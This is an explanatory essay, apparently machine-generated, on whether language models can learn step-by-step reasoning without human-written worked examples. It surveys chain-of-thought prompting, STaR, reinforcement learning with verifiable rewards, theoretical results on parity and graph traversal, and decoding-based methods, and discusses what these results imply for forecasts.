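# Can Language Models Learn to Reason Before Answering Without Worked Examples, and What Would That Mean for Forecasts?

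## What it means to learn reasoning without worked examples

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Developers make such a model by pretraining, in which they repeatedly adjust the network's internal numbers on an enormous body of text so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The result is called a base model. It can answer a question to the extent that the answer is a likely continuation of the question, and the training objective does not require any reasoning steps between the two.

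A language model can get a problem wrong if it answers without writing out its working. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) includes a grade-school problem in which a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 to make lunch and then buys 6 more. When the prompt's sample solution gave only a final number, the model answered 27. When the sample solution spelled out its arithmetic, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9. The steps a model writes before its answer are called a chain of thought. "Rationale" is the broader term for any written steps that lead to an answer, whoever wrote them. The steps help partly because each token the model writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next one, so the intermediate result is already in the text when the model has to add 6.

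Someone has to write each worked solution, and good ones are much scarcer than plain text. Whether a model can learn to reason before answering without them therefore matters for forecasts of how fast machine reasoning will improve.

### What prompting showed

The idea predates 2022. In 2017, Wang Ling and colleagues trained a model on written rationales for algebra problems. Gwern's *'inner monologue (AI)' directory*, a reading list, includes forum posts from 2020 in which 4chan users got OpenAI's GPT-3 to work through arithmetic in the voice of a fictional character. It also includes a 2021 paper on "scratchpads" for intermediate results.

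Wei and colleagues turned the trick into a general method, chain-of-thought prompting, which involves no training. They wrote out eight problems with worked solutions, placed them before each new question and let the model continue. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, this raised the score of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM from 17.9% to 56.9%. They also ran controls on a smaller Google model, LaMDA, which scored 6.5% without steps and 14.3% with them. It scored 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, and 6.1% when it gave the steps after the answer. So the extra tokens did nothing by themselves, and the steps had to come before the answer. Small models gained nothing from the method, and the 8-billion-parameter PaLM fell from 4.9% to 4.1%.

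Eight examples cannot have taught PaLM arithmetic. More plausibly, PaLM learned arithmetic in pretraining, and the examples showed it which kind of continuation to produce. This supports the idea that a model can learn to reason from ordinary text, meaning web pages, books and papers that nobody wrote to teach a model to reason. The support is weak, because ordinary text contains many proofs and homework solutions that people wrote for each other, so "without worked examples" has to mean without examples supplied to teach the model to reason.

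### Four levels of supervision

Many disputes about whether models can teach themselves to reason are really disputes about how much help they had. Four cases need separating.

Rationales written by people are the most direct help for a model learning to reason. The GSM8K training set, for instance, includes solutions written by crowd workers, which a developer can train a model to imitate. Such solutions are expensive to collect, and *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) raises a more serious drawback, which is that imitating them offers no clear path to problems harder than the annotators can solve.

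Rationales written by a stronger model are cheaper. Developers collect the chains of thought of a "teacher" model and train a "student" on them, a process called distillation. In the standard version, which *EKLAV* (2026) describes before proposing a variant, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's reasoning token by token. *TraceForge* (2026) cites DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as a case where training on curated reasoning data transferred ability to smaller models. The student therefore learns from many worked examples, which leaves open how the teacher learned to reason.

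Without worked examples, the trainer has questions and correct answers but no reasoning steps. The model has to work out its own steps, and the trainer can check only its final answer.

Ordinary text doesn't come with set questions or an answer key, so any training signal has to come from the text itself. *Quiet-STaR*, for example, rewards thoughts that help a model predict the text that comes next on a web page.

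A method can work at one of these levels and fail at another. Web text has no answer key, so a method that filters attempts against one can't do so there, and its success with answers is little evidence about how it would do on text. Likewise, small gains from web text are no reason to doubt what a method can achieve with a good answer key.

### STaR: keeping the rationales that worked

The early method that did most to reduce the need for written rationales is the Self-Taught Reasoner, which Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, built on a 6-billion-parameter model called GPT-J. It starts with a pretrained model, a large set of questions with answers, and about ten worked examples. Then it runs a loop:

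1. Put the worked examples in front of each question and let the model write a rationale and an answer.
2. Compare the answer with the key, and keep the rationale if the answer is right.
3. Where the answer is wrong, show the model the correct one as a hint and have it write a new rationale. If that rationale ends at the right answer, keep it and delete the hint, as if the model had needed none.
4. Train the original pretrained model on everything kept.
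5. Return to the first step with the newly trained model, and stop when accuracy levels off.

Zelikman and colleagues use the hinting step, which they call rationalization, because the model otherwise learns nothing from questions it fails, and the loop stalls once the model stops solving new ones. On two-digit addition, one round with hints raised accuracy from under 1% to 32%.

On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the finished model scored 72.5%. The same GPT-J scored 60.0% after training on the answers without rationales, and a version of GPT-3 about 30 times larger scored 73.0% after the same kind of answer-only training. On GSM8K, the finished model still did poorly, scoring 10.7%, compared with 5.8% after training on answers alone.

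STaR therefore belongs almost entirely to the answers-only level, though it uses ten human-written rationales in the first round to get the model to write steps in a usable form. Every round uses the answer key to select rationales, and without it the loop would have no way to separate good ones from bad ones. Later researchers replaced the key with the majority answer among many attempts, which works, though *Quiet-STaR* notes that final accuracy is lower. The model must also already succeed some of the time. With GPT-2, an older and weaker model, the loop could not get going even on addition.

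Filtering rationales by the answer key also lets bad reasoning into the training set, because a guess on a five-option question is right about one time in five, however bad its rationale. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling more varied attempts made this worse, since more of them reached the right answer by wrong reasoning.

Underneath, the loop is close to reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and a reward makes the successful ones more likely. The quantity STaR approximately maximizes is

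$$J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{\hat r_i, \hat y_i \sim M(\cdot \mid x_i)}\left[\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i = y_i)\right]$$

Here the model $M$ reads question $x_i$ and writes a rationale $\hat r_i$ and an answer $\hat y_i$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if $\hat y_i$ matches the answer key's $y_i$ and 0 otherwise. The gradient of $J$ therefore multiplies every wrong attempt by zero, which has the same effect as discarding the wrong rationales.

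### Training stages, and what they can hide

Training on the kept rationales is a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means further training a model to imitate example answers, often with rationales. The examples may come from people, a teacher model or the model itself, so readers can't infer the level of supervision just from knowing that a paper used SFT.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) drops the imitation. The model writes its own attempts, a checker compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name, and its objective is the checker's score minus a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model:

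$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(x)}\left[\,v(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)\right]$$

Here $v$ is the checker, the penalty measures how far the trained model $\pi$ has moved from the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. No term in the formula evaluates the reasoning steps. The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was rewarded for the correctness of its answers and the format of its output. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that these rewards did not directly depend on the content of the reasoning. Researchers often call RLVR "zero RL" when it starts directly from a base model, as *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) explains.

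The "zero" means that no fine-tuning came between the base model and the reinforcement learning. The base model may still have seen rationales written for training during mid-training, a stage between pretraining and later tuning that uses selected text, often rich in mathematics, code or reasoning. *OctoThinker* (2025) reports that the term "mid-training" first appeared in an OpenAI job advertisement in mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and offers its own, in which the specialized data stays mixed with general text. *ReMiT* (2026) adds that developers usually shrink the size of each training update towards zero during this stage, which helps the model retain what it has just learned. Models are often called "base" models both before and after mid-training, so the "zero" label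 can cover quite different training histories.

Worked examples at this stage help later. Liu and colleagues gave 1-billion-parameter models a mixture containing 12% mathematics, with step-by-step explanations. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, those models had a prediction error of 0.851, compared with 0.942 for models that had seen only web text. Mixtures of general instructions, general knowledge or better web pages changed the error by at most 0.001.

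*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traces where reasoning models picked up the word "wait". They often write it before going back over a step, and many people took it as a sign that reinforcement learning had taught them to reconsider. In OLMo-3, a model whose developers released every training stage, the word appears about 0.04 times per thousand tokens after pretraining and 4.03 times after mid-training, which included reasoning traces from other models. The word became frequent in only one of 18 zero-RL runs that started from base models lacking it, but in 13 of 14 models made by fine-tuning such base models on reasoning traces.

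The comparison identifies the training stage at which the word appeared, but not the particular documents it came from. The same 18 runs raised accuracy on a set of competition-style mathematics problems by a median of 42.9 percentage points, and almost all of them did so without the word. A model can therefore inherit a visible style of reasoning from earlier supervision, but it can also improve a great deal without that style. Some of the improvement does not reflect better reasoning, since base models can score badly simply because the test's format does not suit them.

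### Counting attempts with pass@k

A higher score after training leaves open whether the model can now solve new problems or merely solves the old ones more reliably. The usual tool for telling these apart is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled attempts at a problem is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing $n$ attempts, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, and counting the $c$ correct ones:

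$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain no correct one. Suppose a model makes ten attempts and two are right. Of the 120 possible groups of three attempts, 56 contain no correct one, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53, while pass@1 is 0.20. Chen and colleagues show that the simpler estimate, 1 − (1 − 0.2)³, or about 0.49, is biased. The score for a benchmark is the average over its problems.

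If a trained model beats its base model at pass@1 but the base model catches up at large $k$, training has mostly made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. Researchers call this sharpening. They call it expansion when the trained model solves problems that the base model misses even after very many attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a clear case of sharpening. It examines 29 GSM8K problems that a small mathematics model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right after it. The original model, sampled 64 times on each problem, had a pass@1 of 0.235 and a pass@64 of 1.00, so it could already find every one of the "new" solutions. But these are easy problems, and with 64 tries at a short numerical answer, some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

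### Three separate questions

Whether a model can learn to reason before it answers has to be considered separately for each level of supervision. When training supplies only the correct answers, a model seems to need little pretraining to benefit. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to a 1-billion-parameter model after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining. GSM8K accuracy rose from about 2% to about 18%, although some runs at that stage did not improve.

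The learned habit may not be general, since a model could acquire a routine for school arithmetic that is useless elsewhere. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, ask whether reinforcement learning builds new procedures or reweights old ones. On a circuit-simplification task, their trained model found shortcuts within 16 attempts that the starting model rarely produced in 1,024. The shortcuts also carried over to a type of problem that training had never required. Training therefore expanded what the model could do, with some transfer, but only within one narrow kind of task.

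Forecasts depend on both answers and on what limits further growth. If reasoning needs human rationales, the limit is the supply of capable annotators. If it needs only answers, the limit is the supply of checkable problems, and if ordinary text is enough, the limits are compute and text. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained models on human chess games, fine-tuned them on synthetic reasoning traces, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles with verifiable rewards. The prediction error at the end of pretraining forecast performance after a given amount of reinforcement learning quite well. Forecasters would like to have a law of this kind, but this one describes the return on compute when worked examples are part of the training.

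## Why thinking first could help predict ordinary text: the theory

A rationale that a model writes for itself adds no new facts about the world, so it isn't obvious that writing one first could help the model predict the next token. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge in their Quiet-STaR paper that, in principle, a rationale gives no advantage over a model that already predicts the text perfectly.

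The proof is short. Call the text so far $X$, the text to come $Y$ and the rationale $R$. The model writes $R$ after reading $X$, perhaps with some random sampling, but without seeing $Y$. Anyone who knows $X$ therefore learns nothing more about $Y$ from $R$:

$$p(Y \mid X, R) = p(Y \mid X)$$

A perfect predictor already gives the probabilities on the right. More generally, processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about something else. This is a theorem of information theory called the data processing inequality.

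The theorem doesn't account for limits on computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. By the standard definition, they contain plenty of information about the opponent's plans, but a reader who can't decrypt them can't use it. Decrypting them adds no information by that definition, but it creates usable information for a reader with limited computing power. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, apply the same idea to learning. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games without seeing any human games. Its inputs were the rules and a learning algorithm, both short to write down, so on the standard accounts it learned almost nothing. Finzi and colleagues avoid this absurd result by measuring information relative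 to an observer with limited computing power.

A language model is an observer of that kind. A rationale can be useful either because the model can do only limited computation before each token, or because its training data includes only some of the combinations of facts that a question might involve.

### Limited depth

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer does a lot of work in parallel, but a calculation whose steps each depend on the previous one can advance only a little per layer. When the model writes a token and reads it back, the calculation gets another pass through all the layers.

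*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) makes this precise. Without written steps, the number of layers limits how many operations the model can do one after another. With $T$ written steps, the limit rises to $T$, and a transformer of fixed depth can compute anything that a circuit of $T$ logic gates can. But the number of steps has to grow with the problem. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that if it grows only as the logarithm of the input's length, the model still can't work out whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links (assuming, as most complexity theorists do, that certain classes of problems differ). *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that even a small increase in the number of steps enlarges the set of problems the model can solve.

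Training can't get around the limit. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if someone replaces a finished chain of thought with anything that ignores its content, accuracy falls to what a circuit of fixed depth could achieve, however the model learned. He and colleagues tested this by giving small transformers sequences of permutations from a set of 60 and asking for the single permutation that results from applying them all in order. Transformers that wrote out the running result solved every length tried, from 8 to 128. With the chain erased, their accuracy fell to chance, or one in 60. He and colleagues also erased the chains of open reasoning models on two sets of competition mathematics problems, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. This is weaker evidence, because nobody knows how well a fixed-depth circuit could do on those problems, and a model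 trained to write chains may be bad at answering without one only because it lacks practice.

The depth argument explains why written steps help with long calculations, but predicting most ordinary sentences probably doesn't require long calculations. The argument also concerns what a network can represent, and a network may be able to represent a solution that it never learns from its data.

### Limited data: the locality of experience

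The second argument would hold even for a network with unlimited layers. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, observe that documents tend to mention directly related things together. An encyclopedia's page on France names its capital, and the page on Paris describes the city's climate, but few pages connect France with Paris's climate. A model asked about the climate of France's capital has to rely on a link it has rarely seen if it answers immediately, but it can use two links it has seen often if it first writes that the capital is Paris. Prystawski and colleagues call this pattern the locality of experience, and they suspect that it also explains why reasoning helps people, who see only what is near them in space and time.

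A small example shows the size of the effect. Suppose A, B and C are yes/no facts, each true half the time. Some documents mention A and B together and others mention B and C, but none mentions A and C. In each pair that does appear, the two facts agree 90% of the time, and A affects C only through B. A model now reads that A is true and has to predict C. It has no data on that pair, so its best direct guess is 50%. If it goes through B, there are two ways for C to be true. Either both links hold, or both fail and the failures cancel:

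$$P(C \mid A) = 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

The average prediction error for C, measured as in pretraining, falls from 1 bit to about 0.68 bits. The model has received no new data. It has combined two things it had already learned to infer a third that was only implicit in its training text. A rationale can therefore improve prediction without contradicting the perfect-predictor argument, because a perfect predictor would have assigned 82% without needing one.

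Prystawski and colleagues prove a general version for chains of variables in which only neighbours appear together. They assume a learner that fits its data but is also pulled towards uniform guessing. Its estimates for neighbours fall between the true probability and a uniform guess, and for pairs it has never seen, it guesses uniformly. Going through the intermediate variables then always gives a smaller systematic error than answering directly. In the example, this pull might shrink the model's 90% to 80%. Going through B would then give 68%, which is closer to the true 82% than the direct guess of 50% is.

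To test the idea on transformers, they built artificial worlds of 100 yes/no variables, with random links through which some variables influence others (a Bayes net). For each of ten such worlds, they trained a small transformer from scratch on a million samples. Each sample listed the values of a few variables from one neighbourhood of the network, and 25 strongly related pairs never appeared together in any sample. The transformer then had to estimate the probability of one member of such a pair given the other.

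The model either predicted the target directly or first wrote down the values of intermediate variables, which were chosen by the researchers in some tests and by the model in others. Both indirect methods, averaged over ten attempts, were significantly more accurate than direct prediction. The model did about as well with its own choice of variables as with the researchers' choice, and in 70% of cases the variables it wrote covered every path of influence between the two variables in question. The benefit vanished when the researchers made it write irrelevant variables, much as rows of dots had not helped LaMDA.

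Training on local samples also required less data. A model trained on them and using intermediate steps reached its accuracy after about 200 million tokens. Another model, which trained on samples listing all the variables, including the test pairs, and answered directly, needed about 650 million tokens to reach the same accuracy.

The format of the training samples makes the result less surprising. Each sample began by naming its last variable, marked as the target, and then listed the other variables leading to it. Unlike most web pages, the samples showed at the start where they would end. They therefore already had the form of a rationale, and the model only had to continue in the format it knew.

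### When the detour stops paying

In the same experiments, intermediate steps helped little under two conditions. For strongly related pairs that appeared together in the local samples, direct prediction was already almost exact, with a mean squared error of 0.004 or less, so intermediate steps had almost nothing to improve. They also helped little when each sample listed nearly all the variables, even for pairs that never appeared together.

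Grouping the wrong variables together removed the benefit for a different reason. In one control, Prystawski and colleagues took the neighbourhoods from one network and the values from another, so that variables often appeared together without influencing each other. The model learned few dependable links and mostly relied on how often each variable was true overall. The benefit therefore requires text in which things that appear together are also informative about each other.

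The links also have to be fairly strong. In a chain of facts where neighbours agree 60% of the time, facts two steps apart agree only 52% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. Prystawski and colleagues deliberately chose networks with strong links and call this an important precondition.

In the experiments, intermediate steps made predictions worse than direct answers when the model sampled only one or two attempts, and helped once it averaged over more than three. The three-fact example shows why. Suppose neighbours agree 80% of the time, so the right answer for C is 68%. A direct guess of 50% has a squared error of 0.032. A model that writes down one guess about B and treats it as fact will predict 80% for C when the guess matches A and 20% when it doesn't, for an average squared error of 0.058. If it averages ten such attempts, the error falls to 0.006. A rationale replaces a constant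 error with a random one, which improves predictions only if the links are strong or the model can average several attempts.

*An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) analyzes a simplified model in which reasoning means repeatedly refining an estimate. In this model, extra rounds of refinement help most after rich pretraining, but after limited pretraining they tend to amplify errors or stop making a difference.

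Real language models show some sign of locality. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, scrambled finished rationales and measured how well models answered after reading them. Shuffling the sentences reduced performance only a little. Even with all the words in random order, models did much better than with no rationale, and keeping the words in order within short windows, often of only three words, recovered much of the remaining benefit. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from associations between nearby words. But these models were reading finished rationales, and the order of the steps may matter more while a model is writing them. A study by He and colleagues also found that shuffling sentences was harmless in competition mathematics, but that shuffling individual tokens was as bad as deleting the chain. Perhaps unordered words are enough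 to indicate the answer to some questions but not others.

### Parity: when worked solutions are rare

Prystawski and colleagues' models wrote intermediate steps because their training samples were full of them. Much of the web states conclusions and only occasionally shows the working. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) study what a model learns from such a mixture and why reinforcement learning afterwards can change its behaviour so quickly.

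Their main task is parity, which asks whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. For 1, 0, 1, 1 the answer is 1, meaning odd. A short training sequence gives the bits and then the answer. A long one gives the bits and then the running parity after each bit, here 1, 1, 0, 1, where the last entry is the answer. Each entry depends only on the previous entry and one new bit, so a model learns the long form easily. The short form is extremely hard to learn, because flipping any one bit flips the answer, and a model that has worked out part of the pattern does no better than one that has worked out nothing. Researchers believe that the number of examples a neural network needs to learn the short form grows exponentially with the number of bits. Even a shallow transformer can represent parity, so the difficulty is in finding the solution with a reasonable amount of data, not in the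 model's depth.

Suppose a share $p$ of the training sequences are long. After pretraining, the model writes a long, correct solution with probability $p$, and otherwise gives a short answer that is right half the time. But developers often have a model choose its most probable token at each point, which is called greedy decoding, and then the long solutions can vanish altogether. The long form always starts by repeating the first bit, and a random short answer matches that bit half the time. Once the model has written the first bit, the probabilities of carrying on and of stopping are

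$$P(\text{continue}) = \frac{2p}{1+p}, \qquad P(\text{stop}) = \frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

The model is more likely to continue than to stop only if $p$ is above 1/3. At $p = 0.25$ it stops with probability 0.6, so under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable option, it always stops and its answer is just the first bit. In the experiments with 50 bits, accuracy stayed at about 50% after more than 12 million training sequences. Accuracy switched to near-perfect at a share of about 1/3, as the formula predicts.

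Reinforcement learning changes the shares. In the STaR loop, all of the long attempts survive the filter for correct answers but only half of the short ones do, so the share of long solutions after each round is

$$p_{n+1} = \frac{2p_n}{1+p_n}$$

This doubles the odds of a long solution every round. A share of 25% becomes 40% after one round, which is enough to pass the threshold. Starting from 1%, it takes six rounds to reach 39%. The model's responses get longer, and its greedy accuracy jumps from 50% to 100%. Long solutions become more common because they are correct more often, although the filter does not select for length itself.

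Tsilivis and colleagues prove both halves of this account for a much simpler model made of linear predictors. Pretraining leaves greedy decoding at chance when $p$ is below 1/3, and the number of rounds needed afterwards grows only with the logarithm of $(1-p)/p$. Training stays practical as long as the long sequences are not exponentially rare. The proof uses a reward that checks every written step, which provides more help than checking only the final answer. In their experiments on transformers, a reward for the final answer was usually enough, though with that reward the STaR loop became unstable when sampling was very random.

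The long sequences can be too rare for the amount of pretraining. When they made up 5% of the data, reinforcement learning after 20,000 pretraining steps did not work reliably with any of the three algorithms tried. It worked more often after 50,000 steps. Multiplication gave similar results. For two 5-digit numbers, with worked solutions in a quarter of the data, reinforcement learning raised greedy accuracy from near zero to near 100%. For 7-digit numbers, with worked solutions in 10% of the data, the model did not learn the long method during pretraining in any of three runs, so reinforcement learning could not amplify it.

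A test with a pretrained language model gave a similar result. Tsilivis and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K but kept the worked steps in only 5% of the examples. Its accuracy levelled off below that of a model fine-tuned with all the steps. Reinforcement learning then quickly raised its accuracy above that model's, which the researchers attribute to abilities from Llama's original pretraining.

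The parity result is sharpening in the sense used earlier, because the model could already produce the correct method and reinforcement learning made it dominant. Someone who looked only at greedy answers would have seen the score jump from chance to perfect and might well have called it a new ability.

### Graph traversal: when there are no worked solutions

The parity models were at least trained on complete solutions. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) ask whether rewarding final answers can produce a step-by-step method in a model that starts with only a slight tendency to take the right kind of step.

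Their task uses two separate chains of $n$ points each, joined by one-way links. The model gets a starting point and all the links in arbitrary order, and has to name the last point in the starting point's chain. No transformer of fixed depth can do this reliably in a single step when the chains are long, again under a standard assumption in complexity theory. With written steps, a single layer is enough, since the model can look up the link that leaves the current point, write down where it leads and repeat.

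The reward is 1 if the model finishes at the correct end and 0 if it finishes at the other one, whatever route it takes. A model could wander back and forth along the correct chain for a very long time and collect nearly full reward. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that training still favours the direct route, provided enough of the training problems start near the end of a chain. The probability of moving to the next point in the chain then rises as close to 1 as desired, in a training time that grows with the square of the chain's length. The learned method also works from any starting point, including ones much further from the end than any in training.

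Without the easy problems, training fails. If every problem starts at least some fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behaviour stays practically unchanged even after a training time that grows exponentially with $n$. An untrained model occasionally jumps to an unrelated point, after which it is equally likely to finish at either end. If it has a 10% chance of jumping at each step, it gets through two steps without a jump 81% of the time, but through 50 steps only about 0.5% of the time. On long problems the reward is therefore close to a coin toss whatever the model does at any one step, so training gets almost no information about which steps are good. On a two-step problem, a good step noticeably raises the chance of reward, so the model can learn it. Solving a long problem requires repeating that same step.

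Tests of the prediction used two language models with about 3 billion parameters each. The models were given shuffled systems of equations in which every variable is 0 or 1 and depends on others. The reward depended on the final answer and the output format. All the tests used the hardest problems, where the longest path of dependencies has 14 links and guessing is correct about 50% of the time.

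| Training problems | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest only | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| All levels, easy to hardest | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| Easy to medium, none of the hardest | 91.6% | 98.6% |

Training on easier problems nearly solved the test problems, while training on the test problems themselves barely helped. Variety doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen reached 96.8% with three levels of difficulty ranging from easy to hard, but 52.9% with three hard levels. Training on only very simple problems didn't carry over to the hardest ones.

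Both language models were "Instruct" versions, which had already been trained to follow instructions and had very probably seen many written solutions. The table is therefore weak support for the claim that a model can learn to reason without worked examples, though it is good evidence about which problems to train on. The proof covers a one-layer network with simplified attention, only part of which changes during training. It also assumes that the model starts out more likely to step forwards than backwards. Ran-Milo and colleagues relaxed most of these assumptions in small experiments and still saw the effect.

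### The steps have to be there already

These results are about toy tasks, and the two proofs about reinforcement learning concern linear models far simpler than any language model in use. Numbers such as the 1/3 threshold may not hold for web text, where solutions come in many lengths and a wrong answer rarely comes from guessing between two equally likely options. In all three cases, however, thinking helps because the model starts with short steps, or the beginnings of them, and learns to combine them. Prystawski and colleagues supply dependable links between neighbouring facts, Tsilivis and colleagues supply a minority of complete solutions, and Ran-Milo and colleagues supply a slight bias in the right direction and some problems short enough to reward it. None of the proofs shows a model inventing the elementary step.

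The size of the steps also matters. In a variation on the parity task, Tsilivis and colleagues added a third kind of sequence that skipped every other running result. The model learned the complete sequences before the ones with gaps. Written reasoning is full of gaps, because writers leave out what their readers can fill in. Ordinary text therefore probably meets the condition better in subjects like schoolbook arithmetic, where every line is likely to be written out, than in subjects like business decisions, where the thinking mostly isn't.

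The theory also doesn't include a proof for Quiet-STaR's setting, where the model's only reward is better prediction of the text that follows. Prystawski and colleagues don't train their model to write better thoughts, and both studies of reinforcement learning use a checker that has the right answer. The reward from better prediction is bound to be weak. In the three-fact example, a well-averaged thought reduces the loss by about a third of a bit on the one token that depends on a distant link, and by nothing on the surrounding tokens that nearby words already determine.

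## What models can do after training on text alone

The toy models in the theory learned to reason before answering only because they had already learned the steps, or something close to them, in earlier training. Several research groups have looked for such steps in real base models that had not yet been trained to reason.

### Chains of thought behind the first token

Greedy decoding could hide the full solutions that the parity models had learned. Wang and Zhou (2024) found something similar in real language models in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*. They gave Google's PaLM-2 questions in a plain question-and-answer format, with no worked examples and no request for steps. When they asked whether the actor Nicolas Cage was born in an even or an odd year, greedy decoding gave "odd". When they made the model begin with its fourth most likely first token instead, it correctly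 wrote "1964, an even year".

Their method tries each of the ten most likely first tokens and continues greedily from each. It then has to choose among ten answers without an answer key. A majority vote is unreliable, because many of the ten are direct guesses, so Wang and Zhou choose the answer that the model gives most confidently. They measure confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest tokens, averaged over the tokens of the answer:

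$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|\text{answer}|}\sum_{t \in \text{answer}} \left(p_t^{(1)} - p_t^{(2)}\right)$$

On the Cage question, the gap was 0.12 for the greedy answer and 0.95 for the answer that gave the year first. On the first 100 GSM8K questions, 88% of the most confident answers came with a chain of thought.

| GSM8K accuracy of base models | Mistral-7B | PaLM-2 Large |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 9.9% | 34.8% |
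| Majority vote over ten ordinary samples | 12.9% | 40.6% |
| Most confident of ten first tokens | 25.1% | 63.2% |
| One attempt, with a request for steps | 17.5% | 75.1% |

Asking PaLM-2 for steps worked better than searching ten continuations and took about a tenth of the compute. The search is still useful evidence, because nobody had told the model to write steps. The search also brought the base model's score close to the 67.8% achieved by a version trained to follow instructions.

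The hidden chains are short, however. On a task of tracking a coin through a series of possible flips, the search raised PaLM-2's accuracy from 70% to 94% with two rounds, but only from 48% to 55% with four. Guessing gets about 50%. Wang and Zhou found that the model could write correct chains of one or two steps but began to struggle at three. On longer arithmetic problems, it tended to calculate from left to right, ignoring the order of operations. Worked examples in the prompt helped more on these artificial tasks, mostly because the model copied the procedure from them. So Wei and colleagues' eight examples plausibly just brought out what PaLM already knew about school arithmetic, but this explanation is weaker for unfamiliar tasks.

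The confidence measure also requires locating the answer in the text, which is easy for a number but hard for a free-form answer. *GCoT-Decoding* (2026) extends the method to free-form answers.

### How far better sampling goes

If RLVR merely sharpens a base model, then sharpening the model's probabilities directly, with no training, should work about as well. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this. Their sampler aims to produce each complete response $x$ with a probability proportional to a power of the probability $p(x)$ that the base model gives it:

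$$\pi(x) \propto p(x)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = 4$$

Lowering the temperature, the usual way to make sampling less random, sharpens the choice of each token separately, whereas power sampling in effect takes account of where a token leads. Suppose a response that starts with A can continue in only one way, with a total probability of 0.4, while a response that starts with B can continue in two ways, with a total probability of 0.3 each. Raising the first token's probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling them makes A come up only 16% of the time. Power sampling does the same to the probabilities of whole responses, so A comes up 61% of the time.

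Computing these probabilities exactly would require adding up every possible response. Karan and Du approximate them by writing a block of 192 tokens, picking a random earlier point and rewriting everything after it. The sampler then keeps either the old version or the new one, favouring the one to which the base model assigns a higher probability. With ten rewrites per block, a typical answer uses about nine times as many tokens as usual. Karan and Du compared this method with RLVR on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

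| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | RLVR on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |

On MATH-500, power sampling closed 87% of the gap between ordinary sampling and RLVR for one model and 86% for the other. Lowering the temperature alone closed 67% and 54%, so much of RLVR's apparent gain came from correcting overly random sampling. On programming, power sampling beat RLVR, though the RLVR models had trained only on mathematics. Karan and Du also report that power sampling beat RLVR by a wide margin on a third model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. This result is weak evidence because the model had already had instruction training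 and because RLVR lowered its programming score from 21.3% to 13.4%, which suggests a poor training run.

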